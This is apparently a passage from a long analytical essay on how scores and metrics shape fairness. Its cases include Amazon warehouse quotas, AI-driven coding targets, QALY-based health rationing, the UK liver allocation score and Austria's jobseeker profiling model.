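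A later study by Koster and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, complicates the contrast between maximising a total and sharing fairly. In the study's game, players received resources from a common pool and chose how much to give back. If they kept too much, the pool ran out. This time the AI system's objective was the total return to all players, with no term for equality, yet it learned to share widely and produced a larger and more equal surplus. Players who received nothing had nothing to give back, so leaving them out would have shrunk the pool for everyone. A utilitarian could cite this as an example of maximising the total leading to equality. But the result depended on every player being able to contribute if included, and a maximiser would have no such reason to include anyone who could never give anything back.

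Other researchers now use language models to simulate the citizens. In the LLM Economist (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave up to 100 simulated workers backgrounds based on US census data and used another model to propose tax rates. In some versions the workers also voted. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the votes are only informative if the simulated citizens judge fairness as real ones do. In the pirate study, the models matched individual people's answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time, so real voters might reject a tax that simulated voters approved.

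After studying what their system had learned, Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that worked in a similar way and that people could understand. They went back to real players to test it, and the players liked it better than the original. The game was played for small sums, but the result suggests that AI systems could help find good rules without having to apply them. A benefits office could publish such a rule, and Cal could check whether the clerk had followed it.

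## Observation at work: quotas, monitoring and output targets

Many employers use software to do part of a supervisor's job, such as drawing up shifts, setting targets or starting disciplinary action. This is called algorithmic management. Researchers can rarely assign it to workplaces at random, so most of the evidence comes from the records of firms that chose to adopt it.

### From a scan to a warning

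Amazon's American warehouses are among the best-documented cases, largely because of the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). The committee's majority staff, who wrote it, heard from nearly 500 current and former workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The company's internal documents are better evidence than the interviews, because injured workers had more reason than others to come forward and the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, was a well-known critic of Amazon.

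A worker's scanner records the time of each scan, so the software can calculate how many items the worker handles an hour, the average number of seconds between scans, and how long the worker has been idle.

Employers then set an expected rate. Workers who sealed small packages reported a rate of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Another worker had a card that allowed 37 seconds to fetch, scan, pack and label an order, whether it contained one item or 30. She was supposed to pack 80 boxes an hour, which would take 49 minutes at that pace and leave 11 for everything else.

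Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It told the Senate HELP Committee that each week it compares people doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline. If 100 workers all become 10 per cent faster, five of them are still in the slowest 5 per cent. In 2020, the system flagged the slowest workers only if they were also working at less than half the expected rate, so someone expected to reach 300 was not flagged at 151. The committee's staff couldn't establish whether this condition still applied. Without it, workers can't know at the start of a week how fast they need to be to avoid the risk of discipline.

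The software then issues a write-up, and repeated write-ups can end in dismissal, though Amazon says this rarely happens. A manager can ask a worker to explain idle time and can excuse some of it. In December 2023, one worker explained that 48 idle minutes came from several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, then gave a written warning for the other 34.

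So a person had the authority to make an exception but used very little of it. Managers may have their own reasons to be strict. One junior manager disliked pressing people to speed up ("What if that person's having a bad day?"), but she said her bosses judged her partly by whether she had spoken to the slowest workers.

### Pace and injury at Amazon

In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.8 for all American warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 workers, which averaged 5.4, but it runs 168 of the 255 warehouses in that group. When the Senate HELP Committee's staff removed Amazon from the industry figures, Amazon's rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. That comparison is also imperfect, because other companies' warehouses tend to be smaller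 and may do different work. Moving pallets with forklifts carries different risks from picking out single items by hand.

Amazon set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why its injury rate had fallen 40 per cent below the 2019 level early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The team analysed 42 possible factors using records of about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It concluded that Amazon's decision in March 2020 to stop disciplining people for slowness had helped to reduce injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly. The team also estimated that every 15 hours of extra flexible time off made a reported injury 15 per cent less likely.

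These findings don't prove that pressure injures people. A worker with a sore back may slow down, be written up and only later report the injury. Amazon had also stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid leave at about the same time, and the pandemic changed much else about the work. The Soteria team used a statistical model to separate these causes, but it could adjust only for what had been measured. The team suggested switching speed-related discipline on and off, which might have come close to an experiment. Senior leaders refused, wanting ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries.

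Amazon disputes the committee's account. It says a second team checked Soteria's methods and findings and judged them invalid, according to Silicon UK. The committee's staff add that this team had suggested workers' "frailty" as an explanation for injuries. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that Soteria also came up in a Washington state safety case, which a judge decided in Amazon's favour in July 2024. Regulators appealed the decision.

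In its published reply, Amazon argued that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as the company became faster, but its recorded injury rate fell by 27 per cent between 2019 and 2023. However, 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the fall since 2017 is only about 10 per cent. A company can also deliver faster by putting its warehouses closer to customers, without anyone working faster. The overall trend is therefore weak evidence of how higher quotas affect the workers who have to meet them.

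Soteria's later work suggests that injuries depend on more than pace. The team calculated that some workers could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries if Amazon made other changes, including full staffing and far more unpaid time off. Those changes also included a large increase in write-ups, which is hard to reconcile with the team's earlier findings.

In 2021, another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times people in one picking job could repeat the same movements in a shift before their risk of back injury rose. It also devised a way to keep them below that number. Amazon tested how a limit would affect customers and decided not to impose one.

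The decision resembles Scanlon's example of Jones, who is left in pain for an hour so that a large television audience can watch without interruption. Many customers get their parcels a little sooner, and some workers get bad backs. A utilitarian would ask how many people are in each group, and might well side with the workers, since a parcel that arrives a day late usually does little harm. A company that measures deliveries and labour costs has no particular reason to make that calculation.

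### Monitoring in other workplaces

Most algorithmic management is milder than this. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, it covered more than 6,000 firms, and 90 per cent of the American firms and 79 per cent of the European ones used such tools. These figures include ordinary scheduling software. The OECD found that tools for evaluating workers were very common only in the United States.

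Managers in the survey often thought the software improved their decisions. They also worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the software's decisions, that they couldn't easily follow its logic, and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health. Because these managers use the tools on others, their concerns are perhaps more persuasive than their praise.

Studies of electronic monitoring find small average effects on workers. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in a meta-analysis. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly less satisfied (−0.10), but performed no better (−0.01). A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and also found more stress and no improvement in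 performance. In their analysis, workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive.

An average can hide large differences between workplaces. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Weekly revenue rose by about 7 per cent, far more than the savings from reduced theft, perhaps because waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into sales and tips. A waiter who sells another dessert is also doing what the employer wants, unlike a warehouse worker who skips the ladder to save time.

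### A target of twice as much code

AI has brought output targets to office work that used to be hard to count. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He would judge progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before anyone merges it into the main version of a program.

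*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers who worked at the company at some point between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target about two months early.

The announcement itself seems to have had little immediate effect. Developers' output rose when they began using AI tools and kept rising as they used them more. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by about 50%, although two other methods gave smaller and less certain results. Because everyone received the target on the same day, the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of any other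 company-wide change at the time.

Developers apparently didn't split each change in two to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They were also active on only about one more day a month. This is some evidence that a target needn't lead to gaming, at least when a new tool makes honest progress easier.

Checking other people's code didn't count towards the target. The next table applies the shares that He and colleagues report to the growth in total pull requests, starting from 100.

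| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, so they weren't neglecting the work, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent. This partly fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from another, but reviewers would also have fallen behind if AI had produced the extra code without any target.

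It is unclear whether the company lost anything. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But the share of undone changes would miss code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to repair if it breaks in two years.

The company's bill for its main AI tool also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Counting pull requests leaves out this cost, so it overstates the productivity gain. The extra cost is still small compared with a software engineer's salary.

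Some companies also expect employees to use AI. He and his colleagues cite Shopify, which calls effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. AI use is an input, so an employer who ranked staff by it would place someone who spent $2,000 on AI for a task above someone who did the task equally well for $20.

### More code than anyone uses

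A better test of useful output is whether the extra code reaches anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases.

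The researchers think human work at the later stages limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a low figure, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort needed to turn it into a finished product. As an illustration, suppose a product depends equally on code (C) and human effort (H), and both start at 1. Output is then

(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

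Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps found almost no audience. People may have little spare time for apps, and the data leave out the software that companies write for themselves. Still, measured output clearly rose faster than useful output here, even though nobody had set these developers a common target. A manager who used commits to measure progress would have been badly misled even if nobody had gamed the number.

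### Why keep count?

Employers can't avoid judging their staff, and a supervisor without figures may reward friends. Emilio Castilla (2015) found that pay gaps by gender, race and nationality narrowed at a large company after it made managers more accountable for pay decisions and made those decisions more visible. A known target can also be less stressful than an unknown one. One Amazon worker described an "existential dread" about not knowing the expected rate.

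People can also misjudge their own productivity. In early 2025, the AI research organisation METR timed 16 experienced developers, who took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) now thinks AI probably speeds developers up, but it considers the figures from its follow-up study unreliable because so many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

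Measurement can also protect workers. Researchers could compare Amazon with other warehouses because American employers must record serious injuries. Project Elderwand's limit on repetitions would have used the same kind of count as a quota, but to tell workers when to slow down. The effects of a count depend heavily on who sees it and what they do with it, which makes the observational evidence hard to interpret. Amazon's workers had physically repetitive jobs, constant monitoring and a threat of dismissal at the same time. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare similar workers doing the same job, some of whom could not be punished for their scores.

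### Limits on quotas and monitoring

Lawmakers have started to restrict how employers use quotas. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell workers in writing about any quota and the penalty for missing it. It bans quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. In June 2024, the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give proper written notice at two warehouses. Amazon contested the fine, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against their peers. If courts accepted that argument, employers could avoid the law by ranking workers instead of setting fixed quotas.

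By December 2024, four states had passed such laws. Senator Markey's office (2024) described a federal bill that would also require employers to disclose quotas and ban dangerous ones. The Senate HELP Committee's staff recommended a version that would require quotas to leave workers time to walk to and use the bathroom.

European regulators have relied more on privacy law. In January 2024, France's data protection authority announced a €32 million fine for Amazon's French warehouse business. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that the authority objected to tracking how long scanners were inactive and how fast people used them, and to keeping all the data for every employee. One indicator flagged workers for going too fast if they scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart. In December 2025, France's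 highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and found some of the real-time tracking lawful, according to PPC Land.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses automated decisions more directly. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, but not ordinary warehouse staff. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, and only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also bans automated systems that put undue pressure on workers. Such a ban might have helped the Amazon worker with 48 idle minutes, but a right to a human decision would not have, because a manager made the decision in that case.

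## Observation in health care: rationing by expected benefit

Warehouses count parcels because parcels bring in money. Health services that ration treatment come much closer to measuring welfare, since they estimate how much longer and better patients will live. Their records give some idea of what happens when an institution tries to do roughly what utilitarians recommend, and how this affects the patients who lose by it.

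### The quality-adjusted life year

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health. Economists calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.6 count as 6 QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys of the public. In one method, a person who would give up four of their ten remaining years to be rid of a condition gives it a weight of 0.6.

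The benefit of a treatment is the number of QALYs patients can expect with it, minus the number they can expect without it. A new hip that raises someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds 2 QALYs, even if it doesn't lengthen their life. In 1985, the York economist Alan Williams estimated that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was paying about £750 for each QALY from hip replacements and £14,000 for each QALY from hospital dialysis, nearly 19 times as much.

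According to *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, the QALY approach has been very successful at promoting total health. But it implies that, other things being equal, a hospital should save a healthy person before a disabled one.

### Double jeopardy

Suppose Ana and Cal will both die without an operation that only one of them can have. Either would live another ten years after it, Ana in full health and Cal with a quality of life rated 0.6 because of an unrelated disability. Saving Ana adds 10 QALYs and saving Cal adds 6, so a hospital that maximises QALYs will save Ana.

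The philosopher John Harris called the measure "fatally flawed" for this kind of reason. In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), he argued that it puts disabled people in double jeopardy. Cal has already had the bad luck of being disabled, and his disability also puts him behind Ana for the operation. Harris thought everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, however long or healthy the rest of their life would be.

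*The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014) replies that the measure tracks the size of a benefit and doesn't give less weight to people who are worse off. This is right about treatments that improve quality of life. Raising Cal's quality of life from 0.4 to 0.6 for ten years scores 2 QALYs, the same as raising Ana's from 0.8 to 1 for ten years. But Cal is at a disadvantage when a treatment saves or lengthens his life, because his disability makes each extra year count for less.

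Williams defended QALYs by arguing that money spent on one patient can't be spent on another, so a health service that refuses to compare benefits still leaves somebody untreated. He wanted a QALY to count equally whoever received it, unless the public had reasons to weight it. In the 1990s, he proposed giving extra weight to people who hadn't yet had a "fair innings", or a normal span of healthy life.

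Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, used a thought experiment taken from Rawls. People choose a rule from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which patient, Ana or Cal, they will be. Each person has a 50% chance of survival whether the hospital always saves Ana, always saves Cal or flips a coin. But they can expect 5 QALYs if it always saves Ana, 4 if it flips a coin and 3 if it always saves Cal. Singer and his colleagues concluded that self-interested people would choose to maximise QALYs.

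In *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, Harris (1995) maintained that the charge still stood. He also argued that a random choice would make everyone eligible to survive, whereas QALYs would make only half eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues replied in *Another peep behind the veil* that being certain of a 50 per cent chance is no better than having a 50 per cent chance.

They are right about the odds. But Cal isn't behind a veil, and he would lose every contest of this kind. A weighted lottery that gave Ana 10 chances in 16 and Cal 6 would save 8.5 QALYs on average instead of 10. Someone could reasonably accept that loss to give Cal a chance, and the veil argument doesn't show that this would be a mistake.

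Harris's view also has an awkward consequence. If saving Cal counts the same whether or not he is disabled afterwards, then saving him and curing his disability counts no more than saving him alone, which most disabled people who want such a cure would dispute.

The figure of 0.6 may also be too low, since people with disabilities often rate their own lives more highly than the public does. If Cal's quality of life is really 0.9, saving him adds 9 QALYs and the gap with Ana shrinks from 4 to 1, but the hospital would still save Ana. A better survey would make the measure more accurate, but Sen's point would still hold, because a maximiser gives fewer resources to people who can do less with them.

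Public bodies mostly use QALYs to decide which treatments to fund, not which patients to treat. If a health service funds the operation and has enough surgeons, both Ana and Cal can have it. Double jeopardy is then mainly a risk for people whose condition makes the treatment itself look like poor value, such as a drug that extends the lives of people with a severe disability.

### Oregon's list

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for many transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died that December while his family was still raising money for a bone marrow transplant. State leaders then proposed to insure many more people but cover fewer treatments. They gave the job of ranking treatments to a commission of five doctors, four consumers, a public health nurse and a social services worker (Los Angeles Times,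 1991).

The standard method, which Hadorn summarises in *Oregon priority setting process*, is to divide the cost of each service by its expected health benefit and fund the services with the lowest cost per unit of benefit first. In 1990, Oregon's commission applied this method to well over a thousand pairs of conditions and treatments. It based the quality-of-life weights in its benefit estimates partly on a telephone survey of about a thousand Oregonians.

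The first list ranked capping a tooth just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated. In figures Hadorn published in 1991, a cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 QALYs. The surgery cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years, a gain of 34 QALYs. Both treatments therefore cost a little under $120 per QALY.

The arithmetic makes some sense, because 105 caps cost about as much as one operation and add about as many QALYs. But people objected to treating 105 capped teeth as equal in value to a woman's life. Scanlon's example of Jones and the football match raises the same objection. Hadorn attributed the reaction to a "rule of rescue", the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death whatever the cost.

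The first list also had a worse problem than its principle, which was that it didn't match published estimates of cost-effectiveness. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, found a rank correlation of −0.08 between the two, which suggests that a random list would have been about as good a guide to value for money. The public outcry therefore doesn't reliably show what people think of ranking by cost-effectiveness.

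The commissioners started again by sorting treatments into 17 broad categories, such as maternity care. They ranked the categories by importance to patients and the community, then moved individual treatments by hand where the order looked wrong. Cost now played only a small part. The new list had 709 entries, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top and care for babies born without brains at the bottom. Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of +0.39 for a later list, so these judgements seem to have brought the ranking closer to real cost-effectiveness than the formula had.

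In August 1992, the federal government refused to approve the plan, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Officials objected that the ranking still relied partly on survey answers about quality of life, which could reflect the public's prejudices about living with a disability. Oregon removed those answers, won approval in 1993 and began the plan in February 1994.

Lawrence Jacobs, Theodore Marmor and Jonathan Oberlander concluded in 1999 that the list had hardly rationed anything, since the excluded services saved only about 2 per cent of the programme's costs over five years. Critics had expected the list to deny care to the poor, but the state had insured many people who previously had no coverage. Other states had saved money by removing thousands of families from Medicaid, and had met much less protest.

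### A score for livers

Livers from dead donors are so scarce that doctors have to choose between patients. The British Liver Trust explains that a rule could favour the sickest patients, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain the most extra life from one. These aims conflict because the sickest people may not survive as long after surgery. Most countries put the sickest first. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that British researchers simulated all three approaches and found that choosing the patients who would gain the most extra life reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life.

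NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, adopted that aim in March 2018. It replaced a regional system with a national list for most livers from donors whose brains have died. For each liver, a computer uses 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor to estimate how long the patient would live over the next five years with that liver and without it. The difference between the two estimates is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if their doctors decline it, the offer goes to the next patient.

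In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why the five-year limit matters. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years within that limit. The scores therefore differ mainly because of expected survival without a transplant, which tends to be longer for younger patients. The table illustrates this with invented patients.

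| Patient | Next five years, with liver | Next five years, without | Five-year gain | Whole life, with liver | Whole life, without | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Aged 30 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 35 | 3 | 32 |
| Aged 30, with a second serious illness | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The 60-year-old ranks first when benefit is measured over five years, but the otherwise healthy 30-year-old would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime. So the young lost out partly because the score was a poor proxy for years of life saved. Ranking patients by life-years gained would have put the young first. A patient group had pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme started. The developers chose five years because they lacked data on longer survival.

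A longer horizon wouldn't help every young patient. The third patient ranks last on both measures because her second illness limits what a new liver can do for her. A better measure would correct the mistake about the second patient, but the third would still have a complaint much like Cal's.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, identified another fault in the score. All else being equal, it made the medically implausible prediction that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients without cancer. For about three years, cancer patients rarely received livers allocated by the score. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, so the problem wasn't visible in either model alone. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation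 allocation algorithm*, defended the score and stressed that deaths on the waiting list had fallen.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022 to deal with the cancer problem, but it kept the five-year limit. In 2024, members of Attia's team published a modelling study on age. A passage quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, reports that predicted benefit was higher for older patients who weren't ill enough to join the list than for many younger patients who urgently needed a liver. The same study found that death rates had evened out across age groups after 2018. Someone who thinks the main aim is to stop people dying on the list could count that as an improvement in fairness.

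Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, told the Financial Times in 2023 that she had discovered the score by accident. Narayanan and colleagues recount that her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and that she could not appeal. When she asked the NHS for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. A Kantian would object to that treatment even if the score had been perfect, and a utilitarian should object too, because patients who could question their scores might have exposed the faults sooner.

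### Fewer deaths?

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly after the scheme began, and that the score directed 68 per cent of the relevant livers in the first two years.

Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports that between 6 and 12 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10 to 11 per cent. Survival one year after a transplant didn't change significantly.

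These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score. National sharing began on the same day, so very sick patients could get livers from other regions, and the pandemic disrupted transplants two years later. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved came from national sharing and from a better estimate of who was about to die, since the estimate of survival after surgery hardly affected the ranking.

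The scheme doesn't allocate every liver by expected benefit. About one liver in ten at this stage goes at random to a separate list for people whose liver problems don't fit the score, where waiting time counts. One patient on that list, who waited two years, told the charities about an itch so constant that sleep and work became almost impossible. A score based only on survival gives no weight to such suffering, and the charities asked for quality of life to count as well as later years of life.

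An official review went further than lengthening the horizon. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft, the reviewers recommended a score based on need, which could include measures of quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. They also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating patients' scores. PSC Support, which represents people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed the recommendations but complained that officials had failed for more than five years to make changes already agreed.

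In his end-of-year message in *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 criticism, would help lead its implementation. If the new scheme follows the recommendations, Britain will have moved away from ranking patients by expected benefit after trying it for less than a decade.

### Limits on the QALY

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new medicines the NHS in England should fund, still uses QALYs, but since 2022 it has given extra weight to those gained from treating severe conditions. It measures severity by comparing the QALYs patients can expect under current care with what other people of the same age and sex can expect. If the shortfall is at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95 per cent of what patients would otherwise have had, each QALY from the new treatment counts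 as 1.7. For a shortfall of 12 to 18 QALYs, or 85 to 95 per cent, it counts as 1.2.

NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than two decades. In December 2025, the UK government agreed to raise it to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026, as part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices. A drug that costs an extra £50,000 and adds one QALY would be too expensive under the new limit. With the highest severity weight, that QALY counts as 1.7, which lowers the cost to about £29,400 per QALY, and the drug can qualify.

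Such generosity leaves less care for other patients. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at York estimated that the NHS could produce a QALY for about £13,000 through its existing services. If that is still roughly right, paying £35,000 for one QALY from a new drug means giving up about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere. The loss could come from cancelled clinics or longer waits, and the people affected would probably never know. A prioritarian can accept some loss of this kind for the sake of the severely ill, but it is harder to justify as part of a trade deal.

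American lawmakers have restricted the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stops Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from using a cost-per-QALY limit to decide what it covers. A 2022 law lets Medicare negotiate drug prices but bars it from using research in ways that treat extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A 2024 federal rule forbade federally funded health programmes from denying or limiting treatment using measures that discount the value of life because of disability. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* records that Oregon legislators also supported a ban on QALYs in the state's list that year.

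Analysts can meet the objection and still use numbers. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group, now also reports a measure that counts every added year of life equally, whoever gets it. On this measure, saving Ana and saving Cal score the same. A maximiser could still prefer whoever would live longer.

### Choosing without a number

In the early 1960s, Seattle had one of the first centres for long-term dialysis, with far more patients than machines. An anonymous committee of local citizens chose among those whom doctors judged medically suitable. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* in 1962 that its members considered candidates' income, education, marriage, number of children and churchgoing. Two later critics remarked that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Cal would have done badly there too, because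 the committee judged people's worth to the community, which QALYs at least are not meant to measure.

Influence can also direct money to whole groups of patients. In 2010, the British government set up a fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. Charities and newspapers supported the fund's patients, but nobody campaigns for the unknown people who would have benefited if the money had been spent on other care. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2017 that only 18 of the 47 uses they examined had trial evidence of longer survival, typically by about three months. The fund had cost £1.27 billion by then, which on Claxton's estimate could have bought nearly 100,000 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS.

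However, discretion sometimes corrects a bad metric. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped don't go through the national score. The transplant centre's doctors choose who gets them, and PSC Support calls this "a lifeline" for some patients whom the score disadvantages. It wants the arrangement to continue until the new scheme has been shown to work. But each of those livers could have gone to someone else at the same centre, and without a score or a published rule, that patient would find it hard to tell whether the doctors had chosen well.

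## Observation in public benefits: scoring claimants and jobseekers

Benefit offices use scores to decide whom to help and whom to suspect of claiming too much. The people they score usually have little money and can't go elsewhere, so a mistake hurts them more than it would hurt most customers. If using scores makes officials less compassionate anywhere, we would expect to see it in benefit offices.

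### Austria's three groups

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a model to predict which jobseekers would find work. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment by the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the model's inputs, including age, sex, nationality group, education, health, care duties, past employment and the local labour market. The model did not include motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

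*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* explains that the model gave each jobseeker an "integration chance" score, which was used to sort them into three groups. Separate versions of the model scored people with incomplete or fragmented records, such as immigrants and young adults.

| Prospects | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months | Quick placement in a job |
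| Middle | Everyone else | The full range, including expensive training |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years | Most measures, but not expensive specialised training |

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method and gives the formula for one version. The formula adds a weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. The weights were −0.14 for being a woman, −0.15 for care duties and −0.67 for a health impairment. The model counted care duties only for women.

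A man whose weights add up to zero would be given a 50 per cent chance of finding work. A woman with the same record would be given 47 per cent. If she also had care duties, her chance would fall to 43 per cent, and with a health impairment as well it would fall to 28 per cent.

Many Austrians saw this as official discrimination. AMS replied that the weights described how the labour market treated people, and that leaving them out would hide the disadvantage. A lower score could even help someone. If the weight for being a woman lowered a jobseeker's score from 67 to 64 per cent, she would move from the high group to the middle one and qualify for more support. But a similar weight could move another woman from the middle group to the low one, where she would lose access to the best training. So whether a negative weight harms people depends on what the agency chooses to do for those with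 low scores.

### The case for the middle group

AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. In a short briefing, AMS said it expected to spend its training money more efficiently. Outside providers would take over intensive counselling for people with low prospects, so AMS advisers could spend more time on the middle group and on finding people jobs.

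The reasoning is that people with high prospects will find work anyway and people with low prospects may not find it even with help. Suppose a course raises Ana's chance of a job from 80 to 82 per cent, Ben's from 45 to 60 and Cal's from 10 to 14. Training a hundred people like Ana would put two more of them in work, compared with 15 for people like Ben and four for people like Cal. An agency that wants as many people in work as possible would train people like Ben. A utilitarian would also consider how much good each job does, and would give Cal the course if a job improved Cal's life more than four times as much as Ben's.

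The model predicted only the 80, 45 and 10, and didn't estimate how much a course would help. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found larger effects for women and for the long-term unemployed, two groups whose scores the published Austrian weights tended to lower. Their result is an average over many countries and may not hold for Austrian courses, but it suggests that AMS needed to test its assumption about the middle group before acting on it. Sen's objection would apply only if those tests showed that people like Cal gain little from training.

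### Who was making the decision?

AMS tested the model from late 2018 and planned to make its use compulsory in January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned it, ruling that it lacked a proper legal basis and could amount to automated decision-making. A federal court lifted the ban that December because AMS advisers had the final say.

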